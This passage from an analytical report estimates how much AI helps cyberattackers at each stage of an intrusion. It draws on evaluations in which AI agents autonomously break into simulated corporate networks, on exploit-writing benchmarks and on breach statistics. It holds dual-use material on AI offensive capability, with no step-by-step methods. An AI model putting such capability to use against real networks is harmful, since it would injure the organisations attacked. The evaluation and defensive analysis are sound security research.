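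That assumes the automated part costs nothing. If a person has to check the AI's work, and the checking takes a tenth as long as the whole phase used to, the saving falls to 18 per cent before computing costs. How much checking a model needs depends on its reliability, which a score that gives credit for one success in 200 attempts doesn't measure.

### How far to trust the shares

I would trust the survey's ranking of the phases more than its percentages, and I would trust the ranking only for attacks of the same kind.

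Ten people made all the estimates, and a single specialist made those for six of the thirteen attacks. All ten worked for the same employer, so they may share assumptions about how long tasks take. Google DeepMind's later exercise used the same phases and a very similar method, so it is more a repetition than an independent check.

The specialists also made their estimates with hindsight, from accounts that described every phase of the route the attackers took. Such estimates can easily leave out the time real intruders spend on targets that lead nowhere and on machines that hold nothing useful. This omission probably matters most for reconnaissance and for the search through a victim's network.

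The choice of attacks is also a problem, because Stuxnet and SolarWinds are poor guides to an ordinary ransomware crew, which rents its malicious software. Suppose one member of the crew spends 20 working days on the packaging company: five on reconnaissance, two on preparing the rented software, two on getting in, one on securing access and ten on everything after that. Weaponisation then takes 10 per cent of the time, and making it ten times faster saves 9 per cent. If gaining rights and spreading takes seven of the last ten days, an AI system that only halves that time saves three and a half days, or 17.5 per cent. The survey's averages would direct attention to weaponisation, although this crew would save more time from help with the later stages.

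The survey also assumes a competent Google expert in every estimate, so it has no baseline for capability uplift, such as AI that lets a novice finish a phase for the first time. Specialised knowledge is one of the framework's four costs, but counting an expert's days measures only part of it.

Above all, a stage can take attackers little time and still be where many of their attempts fail. Flynn and colleagues single out evasion and persistence as areas that existing tests neglect and where AI could be particularly effective. Yet installation, which covers persistence, has the smallest share in the survey, and evasion has no phase of its own. Both findings can be right, but the survey can't show how often attempts fail at each stage, because it covers famous attacks, and attacks that defenders stop early seldom become famous.

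*Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021) models each step of an attack with separate values for difficulty, chance of detection and cost, and uses them to calculate how often and how soon the attacker succeeds. Moving the defender's detection effort from one step to another sometimes changed the results in ways that were hard to predict.

If a stage takes one day of a hundred-day intrusion, AI that reduces that time to zero saves the attacker 1 per cent of the total. But if half of all attempts fail at that stage, and AI prevents those failures, the attacker may complete twice as many intrusions. The analyst therefore needs to know each stage's chance of success as well as how long it takes.

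## Estimating AI's effect on reconnaissance, preparation and initial access

Attackers do most of their reconnaissance and preparation out of the victim's sight, so an AI system can try repeatedly without raising an alarm. AI has produced very impressive results in finding and exploiting software flaws. The increase in the number of companies attackers get into also depends on how hard it was to get in before.

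### Reconnaissance

The intruders read about the packaging company's earnings and suppliers and looked for its internet-facing systems.

Language models can do the reading that reconnaissance requires much faster than people can. In Google's survey of famous attacks, reconnaissance made up 19 per cent of the average attack's cost, so making it ten times cheaper would save about 17 per cent. The increase in the number of victims an attacker can study may matter more. A criminal who needs half a day to study one company will do it only for victims who can pay a lot, and will send everyone else the same message. With AI, the criminal can study them all. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response business, describes attackers using language models to replace mass emails with personal messages that build rapport.

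AI can add less to the search for exposed systems, because ordinary programs have scanned the internet for decades. Microsoft (2026), summarising its Digital Defense Report for the year to June 2026, gives a median of 5.3 hours between the start of a container (a packaged program running on a server) and the first attempt to exploit it. AI is probably more useful for sorting the scan results, because attackers have to work out which of several thousand exposed systems belong to a company worth extorting.

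Suppose better sorting lets the crew get into eight of its forty companies instead of four, using the same messages. The crew still has time to finish only two intrusions a month, but it has more networks to choose from. The analyst then has to raise the expected ransom as well as the chance of getting in.

The public evidence on this stage is thin, and most of it is about how often attackers use AI. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These records show what attackers asked for, but not what they would have managed without help, and they leave out anyone Anthropic didn't catch. To measure AI's effect properly, researchers would give two groups of equally skilled people the same list of companies, let only one group use AI, and compare how long they took and how many of their chosen targets were actually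 vulnerable.

Defenders can run the same searches on themselves. A company may find a forgotten server before an attacker does, and it can check the results against its own records, while an outsider has to guess. It can do little to stop attackers from reading about it, because its accounts and suppliers' names are often public for good reasons.

### Finding flaws and building exploits

The best evidence on how AI affects preparation concerns finding software flaws and building exploits for them, rather than other tasks such as renting servers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found and exploited zero-day flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026). Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and started Project Glasswing to give selected companies access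 so that they could secure their own software first.

Some commentators thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about the two skills.

The gain was clear for building exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Many people had seen no difference between the two models, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and both models scored close to the maximum on the older benchmarks.

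Two newer benchmarks show what the index measures. ExploitGym contains 898 real flaws, and ExploitBench contains 41 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Both give the model a description of the flaw to turn into an attack, so they don't measure its ability to find flaws. ExploitGym also switches off the standard protections that a real attacker would face. A seven-month lead on such tests is good evidence of a jump in ability, but it can't go into a cost estimate until someone measures how many days of expert work the model replaces.

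Epoch AI was less sure about AI's effect on finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations was about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April 2026 and about 3.6 times that level in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free computing credits. A large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws, and nobody has published a comparison on a fixed budget.

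The best evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. That seems right, though curl is one of the most heavily audited programs and may have few flaws left. Most companies' software has never been audited as heavily, so the result is weak evidence of what a capable model would find in it.

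Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovering flaws is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That can save a lot of work. Suppose two tools each find twenty real flaws, one with eighty false alarms and the other with ten, and an expert needs two hours to check each report. Checking then takes ten hours per real flaw with the first tool and three with the second. Counting only the real flaws found would not reveal this difference.

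Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was modestly better again. On an Anthropic test that covers both finding and exploiting flaws, it caused at least a crash 80 per cent of the time, against 76.7 per cent for Mythos Preview and 61.5 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Stronger models have followed, so Epoch AI's figures are best treated as a minimum.

Defenders gain from both skills, but more from finding flaws than from writing exploits. They have the source code of their own products and can search it before release. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) describes a system of several AI models that finds flaws, checks that they are real and helps to fix them. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, reported doing a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, though Epoch AI cautions that partners with free credits aren't neutral. The clearest jump in AI's ability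 was in writing exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. An attacker can't get in without an exploit, whereas a defender needs one only to prove that a flaw is real or to decide which flaws to fix first.

### How fast a flaw becomes a weapon

Microsoft puts the median time from a flaw's discovery in the wild to its weaponisation at under 24 hours. DIGIT's *Microsoft Reveals How Quickly AI Is Weaponising Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares this with the 30 to 60 days that organisations can take to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems. Other published times look similar but are measured between different events.

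| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone discovers the flaw in the wild | A usable weapon exists | Median under 24 hours | Microsoft |
| The flaw becomes public | Attackers exploit it | Single-digit days | Microsoft |
| The maker releases a patch | Attackers exploit it | Mean of −7 days | Mandiant |

People usually say that a flaw is "in the wild" when attackers are already using it, so the period Microsoft measures may start after the first victims were attacked. It ends when the flaw has been weaponized, which may be well before anyone uses it against a given company. The figure can't be used to estimate uplift, because Microsoft gives no comparable time for attackers without AI.

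The figure of −7 days comes from *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher's (2026) summary of Mandiant's report, and means that exploitation began an average of seven days before the patch. Kutscher concludes that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. The mean alone can't support that conclusion, because it would also be −7 days if attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it.

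Mandiant's individual cases are more convincing. At least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver business software before the patch of April 2025, and six more did so afterwards. For a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, the numbers were at least two before the patch and three after. Later attackers can learn from the patch. Microsoft's testers describe a patch as a disclosure, because comparing the old and new versions of a program can reveal what the maker fixed. AI makes that comparison faster and more reliable, so it could let the later groups attack sooner.

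### Flaws, passwords and deception

Once the preparation is done, an attacker can choose among several routes in. Mandiant's investigations in 2025, where it could identify the route, divide like this:

| Route | Share | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% | More flaws, and exploits sooner |
| Voice phishing | 11% | Better research for the caller |
| Access another intruder had already gained | 10% | Price and supply |
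| Stolen passwords and other credentials | 9% | Faster sorting of leaked data |
| Malicious or hijacked websites | 8% | More convincing pages |
| Email phishing | 6% | Personal messages in large numbers |
| Insiders | 6% | More convincing false identities |
| A supplier or partner's systems | 5% | Depends on how the supplier was breached |
| Other | 13% | Varies |

These are shares of successful intrusions. They can't show how often each route fails, so an analyst can't use them as success rates.

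Exploits had a similar share in the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly breach report, at 31 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the abuse of credentials (Underhill, 2026, *2026 Verizon DBIR*). The trend in phishing is less certain. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that phishing rose from 7 to 23 per cent of the incidents in Microsoft's data, while Mandiant saw email phishing fall from 14 to 6 per cent. The two companies serve different customers, cover different months and define their categories differently. Mandiant counts phone calls separately, for example, because a live caller can respond to the victim and get around defences that stop emails.

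Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) gives a click-through rate of 54 per cent for phishing emails automated with AI, against 12 per cent for standard ones. Filters were equally likely to block both kinds. If a filter blocked half of 100 emails of each kind, recipients would click on 27 of the AI emails and 6 of the standard ones, so the ratio would still be 4.5.

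That ratio probably overstates the uplift for a skilled attacker. Someone who studies each victim and writes each message by hand should also do better than 12 per cent, and AI would mainly save them time. A click does not guarantee access, because the victim may stop before typing a password.

Even if the full ratio carried over to successful intrusions, its effect on the total would depend on how common the route is. If a route accounts for a share *s* of intrusions and AI makes it *m* times as successful, while attempts and all other routes stay the same, the total number of intrusions changes by a factor of

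1 − *s* + *s* × *m*

With an *m* of 4.5, total intrusions rise by 21 per cent if we use Mandiant's 6 per cent, and by about 80 per cent if we use Microsoft's 23 per cent. The larger estimate is more likely to count AI's effect twice, because Microsoft's figure runs to June 2026 and already includes attacks with AI-written messages.

Defenders can use AI to pick out suspicious messages and logins, but phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, an older measure, may help them more. Coker reports that Microsoft recommends it. It requires more than a password to log in, and a fake website can't relay the extra check to the real one. It protects an account in the same way whether the attacker guessed the password, bought it or used AI to trick someone into revealing it.

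### Do more flaws mean more intrusions?

Finding three times as many flaws with AI would lead to far more break-ins only if the flaws are in software that victims run and expose, attackers exploit them before they are patched, and the attackers couldn't otherwise have broken into those victims. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because many attackers already had easy ways in.

Attackers can still use old flaws. DIGIT reports that 58 per cent of Microsoft's detections for five leading flaws concerned one that became public in 2020, which attackers don't need a new AI model to find. Detections include failed attempts, but attackers would be unlikely to keep trying the flaw if it never worked.

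Ransomware crews can also buy access to a network. In 2025, 30 per cent of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated began with access that another intruder had already gained, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Leaked passwords are another readily available means of access. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that among ransomware victims with an earlier leak, half had the leak in the 95 days before the attack.

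Attackers who use AI seem to use it mostly for familiar methods. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that under 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted actions in data from Verizon and Anthropic involved uncommon techniques. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

Attackers already have many routes into a company, so a new one makes the most difference where the others fail. Suppose a determined attacker using the old routes can get into a badly run company 80 per cent of the time and a well-run one 5 per cent of the time. AI then supplies an exploit for an unknown flaw, which works 30 per cent of the time against either company, independently of whether the other routes succeed.

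| | Old routes only | With the new exploit | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly run company | 80% | 86% | 1.1 times |
| Well-run company | 5% | 33.5% | 6.7 times |

AI helps an attacker a great deal if they want one particular well-run company, but only a little if they will take any victim, because badly run companies are still easier targets. The uplift at this stage may therefore change which targets are within reach more than it changes the number of victims. The crew that attacked the packaging company, for example, already got into more networks than it had time for, so extra ways in would not give it more victims.

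Recent rises in exploitation don't establish AI's effect on initial access. Exploitation of public-facing applications rose from 15 to 24 per cent of incidents in Microsoft's data, and Coker calls a link to AI likely. But a share can rise without any more attacks of that kind if other incidents fall. For example, 15 incidents are 15 per cent of 100 but 24 per cent of 62. In Verizon's data, exploits rose from 20 to 31 per cent of breaches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that the data predate the latest frontier models, and CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that the researchers blame slow patching more than AI.

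### The shrinking time to patch

Even if AI-built exploits add little where older routes still work, they shorten the time every organisation has to install a patch. A company that was safe because it patched within a week may no longer be.

If AI helps attackers exploit flaws sooner, exposure time grows proportionally more for companies that patch quickly. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) gives a median patching time of 43 days, up from 32. Suppose attackers used to start exploiting a flaw five days after it became public, and AI cuts that to one day. A company that patches on day 43 would go from 38 days of exposure to 42, an increase of 11 per cent. A company that patches on day 7 would go from two days to six, three times as long.

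For the slow company, the number of flaws matters more than the speed of attack. If ten serious flaws a year affect its systems, its exposure adds up to 380 days, counting each flaw separately. Faster exploitation raises that to 420 days, and doubling the number of flaws as well raises it to 840. The same changes raise the careful company's exposure from 20 days to 60, and then to 120. The number of reported flaws is rising quickly, with nearly 40,000 published in the first half of 2026, according to Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026).

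The number of days a company is exposed is an imperfect measure of intrusions, and a company that has been exposed all year may already have had intruders. If exploits become easier to develop, more attackers could also target each exposed system, which would hurt companies that are slow to patch without adding to their days of exposure. However, many of the newly published flaws had existed for years, and publishing them with a patch closes routes that attackers might otherwise have found first. Microsoft expects the number of known but unpatched flaws to rise sharply for several years before it falls. During those years, a company that can't patch everything in time will depend more on catching intruders after they get in.

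## Estimating AI's effect after entry: persistence, privilege escalation and lateral movement

After getting in, intruders still have most of their work to do, and until recently they did nearly all of it by hand. In the 2017 data theft from Equifax, a US credit agency, attackers used a known flaw to take over two web servers. On one of them they found plaintext passwords that let them into the database servers, and they copied data from 48 databases. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to illustrate how an attack moves from machine to machine.

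The Equifax attackers couldn't have planned that route from outside, because they had no way of knowing the passwords were there. Since networks differ, intruders have to explore, and what they learn is often ambiguous. If a login fails, the password may be wrong, the account may lack the right to use that machine, or a defender may have just disabled the account. A single mistake, such as an odd command, may also set off an alarm and make the attacker lose all the access gained so far.

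Ordinary automation works poorly for this. Singer and colleagues tested Caldera, a MITRE tool with a library of more than 1,000 ready-made actions, on simulated networks of many machines, and it largely failed. Attackers have needed skilled people to choose the next action.

Murray and colleagues estimate that a completed ransomware attack takes about ten person-days of labour, and they identify lateral movement and privilege escalation as the hands-on work. Their typical ransomware group has about ten members. If each member spends 220 days a year solely on attacks, the group can complete at most 220 attacks a year. If six of the ten person-days go to privilege escalation and lateral movement, an AI system that cuts those six to a tenth would reduce the total to 4.6 and raise the ceiling to about 478 attacks. Eliminating the six days entirely would raise the ceiling to only 550, because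 the other four days of work remain.

In 2025, models by Murray and colleagues suggested that AI would give attackers more uplift in initial access, running malicious code and the ATT&CK Impact tactic than in the other eleven tactics, which include persistence, privilege escalation and lateral movement. But the experts behind these estimates worked from scores on two benchmarks made up of separate tasks, and neither benchmark requires an AI model to find its way through a company's network. Tests that do require this have since produced very different results.

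### The software around the model

Singer and colleagues built forty simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and tested several AI systems on them. In the best existing set-up, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 issued its own commands after receiving a prompt that an expert had helped write. It captured something valuable, such as a key machine or a sensitive database, in three of the forty networks. With Incalmo, a new scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps track of its work), the same model did so in 37.

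The models in the older set-ups wasted effort on irrelevant tasks and often got the commands wrong when they chose the right task. They used fragile methods for persistence, which means keeping access to machines they had taken. Their working memory filled up with the output of earlier commands. Depending on the model, the best older set-up carried out between 1 and 30 per cent of the necessary tasks.

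In Incalmo, the model chooses a goal, such as exploring part of the network or taking over a server, and specialised programs carry it out. Other programs record what the attacker has learned and which machines it controls. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model use. Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model, also succeeded in most of the networks.

Much of the skill was therefore in the programs, which people had written. Analysts who test a model with a poor scaffold will underestimate what a well-equipped attacker could do with it, but they shouldn't credit the model alone for results it gets with a good one.

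The figure of 37 out of 40 counts the networks in which the system got hold of at least one valuable asset. It isn't a 92.5 per cent success rate for single attempts, which Singer and colleagues measure separately. The networks also contained only known kinds of flaws, and nobody was defending them.

### The Last Ones

Most of the recent public evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent or a person attempts a multi-step attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, reports results on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

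The range has around twenty machines in four separate parts of a network. The agent starts with a connection but no passwords, according to The Decoder. It has to find flaws, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI placed the flaws so that at least one route leads to the database.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so AISI expects it would have got further with a larger budget. Scores on the range therefore depend on the token budget, and an attacker with more money may do better.

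AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of the same model. The newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in three of ten. The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure provided little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

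Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The same caution applies to GPT-5.5, which finished two of ten attempts according to The Decoder and three of ten in AISI's later figures. The newer Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since no model had finished that range before.

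Long chains were harder for these models than long single tasks. AISI also sets self-contained problems, six of which take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, with one-fortieth of the token budget it had on the ranges.

Less capable models stop much earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers models that anyone can download and run. The best of them in mid-2026, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from such results whether a model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. The difference matters to an attacker because someone who knows how to do step 12 could get a model past a gap in its skill, while a better scaffold might help a model that loses track, as Incalmo did.

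### A network with no planted route

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately built-in attack path. AISI spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company keeps its corporate, management and research systems separate (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and machines run security software. The agent starts with network access but no account, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems that run Windows.

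GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

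The models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools when needed. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. It is also a large change from 2025, when people had to write the programs that made Sonnet 4 effective.

OpenAI now rates both Astra models "Critical", and Constantin reports that AISI believes the results support this rating. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC concludes that AI progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

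A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, which AISI had not intended. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence about privilege escalation and lateral movement than about initial access.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
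| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

### Steps, completions and cost

The average number of steps completed is most useful for comparing models that can't yet finish every step, since completion rates of zero don't distinguish them. But the steps differ in difficulty, so completing 16 of 32 isn't necessarily half the work.

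An average can also hide two very different groups of runs. Mythos Preview's ten attempts in April totaled about 220 steps. The three complete runs account for 96, which leaves the seven failures with about 18 steps each, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the complete runs. That would make sense if the network had a difficult stretch near the middle and easier steps after it, though the averages alone can't establish this.

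Complete runs matter more when an attacker leaves the agent to work alone, because an agent that stops at step 18 is of little use to someone who wants the protected database. Counting complete runs also avoids multiplying separate scores for each step, which gives too low a figure if a model that succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the next. The number of runs still limits what an analyst can conclude. After twelve successes in twelve runs on Zero Energy, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 78 per cent, the lower limit at 95 per cent confidence.

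If a person is ready to take over when the agent gets stuck, the average becomes useful again, because each step the agent completes saves that person some work. AISI didn't measure how much its models could help a human attacker, but Zorz notes that AISI thinks human steering could improve the results.

Cost per run shows how many attempts an attacker can afford. At advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another downloadable model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, so its low price doesn't make it the cheapest way to take over a network. The cost per completed attack, which is the cost of a run divided by its chance of success, is more useful.

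If an $85 run succeeds three times in ten, a completed attack costs about $283 on average. A human expert needs 20 hours, which would cost about $5,000 at the $500,000 annual salary used in Google's survey. In the cost formula, *k* would be about 18 for this part of the attack, not counting the time people spend setting up the agent and checking its work.

Dividing by the chance of success assumes that the attacker can start again after each failure. AISI can reset its range, but a company that has caught an intruder will change passwords and close the way in, so the attacker may need a new victim.

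### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones has no defenders and little defensive software, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had gained access. Zero Energy had automatic security software, but no staff to investigate alerts and no AI system to respond to them. AISI also had to switch off one group of Windows protections that worked poorly in the simulation, and it used software patches from before September 2026.

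An agent with no reason to avoid detection will probably be noisy. If it were told to stay hidden, it might work more slowly or skip a step it could otherwise complete. In a real network, the median of 15.4 hours would give defenders time to react, though attackers working by hand can make their first move to another machine much sooner.

Other omissions may make the ranges harder than real intrusions. Zero Energy is small and new, with no real users and none of the neglected old systems that companies accumulate. Equifax's attackers relied on that kind of neglect to find the passwords. A range also fixes the starting point, while a criminal can choose among victims, pick the easiest way in, and leave if the network looks difficult. Most organisations now use cloud services to manage accounts, and Zero Energy has none, so its result could overstate or understate what AI can do against them.

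These runs test persistence the least, because nobody restarts a machine, changes a password or removes part of the attacker's software while the agent is working. Although an agent that takes over a network overnight may need little persistence, it is essential to a spy who wants to read a company's mail for two years. The results on The Last Ones and Zero Energy provide almost no basis for estimating how much AI would help such a spy.

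Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, used AI agents to defend a network by strengthening its machines, watching for intrusions and responding while an attacking agent was at work. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took all sixteen machines when there were no defending agents and none when there were. In a company scenario, the defending agents reduced the number of captured machines from eleven to about six, and the attacker progressed a third as fast.

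In the company scenario, a small defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than a leading model did, and it removed malicious software. But it didn't change the passwords and it locked itself out, and the attacker still captured eleven of thirteen machines. This is one of the few published results that bear on persistence, and it suggests that an AI attacker can survive a partial clean-up.

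These experiments probably overstate what an ordinary company would gain. In one set-up, a single defending agent had full control of every machine, and no employees were trying to work while it changed their settings. Some tests stopped after an hour, so an attacker that needed two hours counted as a failure. The defenders repaired weaknesses as well as watching for intruders, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from detection. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell security AI or cyber ranges. Still, a drop from sixteen machines to none is large enough to matter, and results from undefended ranges can't be used to estimate an attacker's chances against an active defence.

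Tests on real networks are rarer than tests on cyber ranges. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention ARTEMIS, a team of AI agents that looked for weaknesses in a university network of 8,000 machines and did better than nine of ten human participants. The complaint that ranges are too small and tidy doesn't apply to this test, but finding weaknesses with permission is easier than exploiting them while defenders try to stop you.

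### A judgement from February 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could not yet carry out cyberattacks on its own because it could not reliably complete long sequences of steps. Models ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and needed a person's help to recover from simple errors. Singer and colleagues had found much the same failures in 2025.

The finding was reasonable when it appeared. Two months later, Mythos Preview still finished a 32-step attack in only three of ten attempts. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was succeeding every time on a harder network that nobody had designed to be solvable. An estimate is out of date if it still gives AI a low chance of completing these stages because AI loses track of long tasks.

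Bengio and colleagues also wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. Whether one has happened has to be judged from recorded intrusions, not from the range results. The range results also don't establish that an agent can do the same against defenders who are watching.

AI's effect also depends on access to the models. AISI switched off the Astra models' safeguards for its tests, but an ordinary customer would face them. In mid-2026, downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and their users can often remove the safeguards. If that gap held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, a downloadable equivalent would appear between March and June 2027. But AISI warns that its figures can't be used to predict whether downloadable models will match jumps as large as those of 2026.

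### When a noisy agent is worth using

The crew that attacked the packaging company took seven days to gain rights and spread. Suppose the crew, working by hand, succeeds at these stages in 60 per cent of the networks it tries. An AI agent needs only half a day of a crew member's time, but it sets off more alarms and succeeds in 20 per cent.

| | By hand | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working time per attempt | 7 days | 0.5 days |
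| Chance of success | 60% | 20% |
| Working time per success | 11.7 days | 2.5 days |
| Networks needed per success | 1.7 | 5 |

The agent cuts the labour per success by almost four-fifths but fails far more often. The crew gets into only four networks a month. If it gave all four to the agent, it would gain control of 0.8 networks a month on average, fewer than the two it already gains control of by hand.

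If AI also helped the crew get into twelve networks a month, the agent would take over 2.4 of them and use six days of the crew's time. Neither kind of help alone gives the crew more victims, but together they let it take over more networks with much less work.

With only four networks, the agent would have to succeed half the time to match the crew's two successes. Whether it could depends on how often an alarm leads someone to remove it from the network, which runs on The Last Ones or Zero Energy can't measure. That rate matters even more to an attacker with one target and one way in, who may not get another attempt after a failure.

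## Estimating AI's effect on impact: ransom, stolen data and disruption

Controlling a company's servers does not by itself earn an extortion crew any money. The crew still depends on people outside the network, such as the directors who decide whether to pay and the launderers who turn cryptocurrency into money it can spend. Similarly, a stolen archive is useless to a spy until someone finds the important documents and acts on them. AI that takes over networks faster may therefore add little at this stage, and its effect differs for extortion, espionage and disruption.

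### How often victims pay

Most victims of extortion now refuse to pay. Coveware, a Veeam company that helps victims respond, publishes the share of its cases that end in payment each quarter. That share fell from 36 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to a record low of 19 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports a slight rise in the third quarter of 2026, but nearly 80 per cent of cases still ended without a payment.

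Other organisations get different rates because they count different victims. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports on 29 negotiations by the security company GuidePoint. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives figures from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency. Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, cites Verizon's breach report. For *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), Sophos surveyed 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware.

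| Who counted | Period | Share that paid | Which victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Second quarter of 2026 | 19% | Its own cases |
| GuidePoint | Third quarter of 2026 | Just under 21% | Its own negotiations |
| Chainalysis | 2025 | 28% | Ransomware victims worldwide |
| Verizon | 2026 edition | 31% | Ransomware victims in its breach data |
| Sophos | Year to early 2026 | 48% | Only victims whose data the attackers encrypted |

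The Sophos figure of 48 per cent applies only to attacks in which the attackers managed to encrypt data, which made up 56 per cent of the attacks in its survey. That is equivalent to about 27 per cent of all attacks, which is close to the Chainalysis figure, so the Sophos result is less of an outlier than it looks. An analyst who uses the 48 per cent must therefore also estimate the chance that encryption succeeds.

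The size of the decline also differs by source. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis' payment rates as 78.9 per cent in 2022, 63.8 per cent in 2024 and 28.8 per cent in 2025. Coveware's quarterly rates fell much less, from an average of about 30 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2025. Part of the fall in Chainalysis' data may come from a larger denominator, since crews claimed 50 per cent more attacks in 2025 and nobody can check every claim.

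The amounts paid are even less certain than the payment rates. The median payment was about $60,000 in Chainalysis' data for 2025, $400,000 in Coveware's data for the third quarter of 2026 and $769,000 in the Sophos survey. The highest median is about thirteen times the lowest, while the highest payment rate in the table is two and a half times the lowest.

### What the victim would be buying

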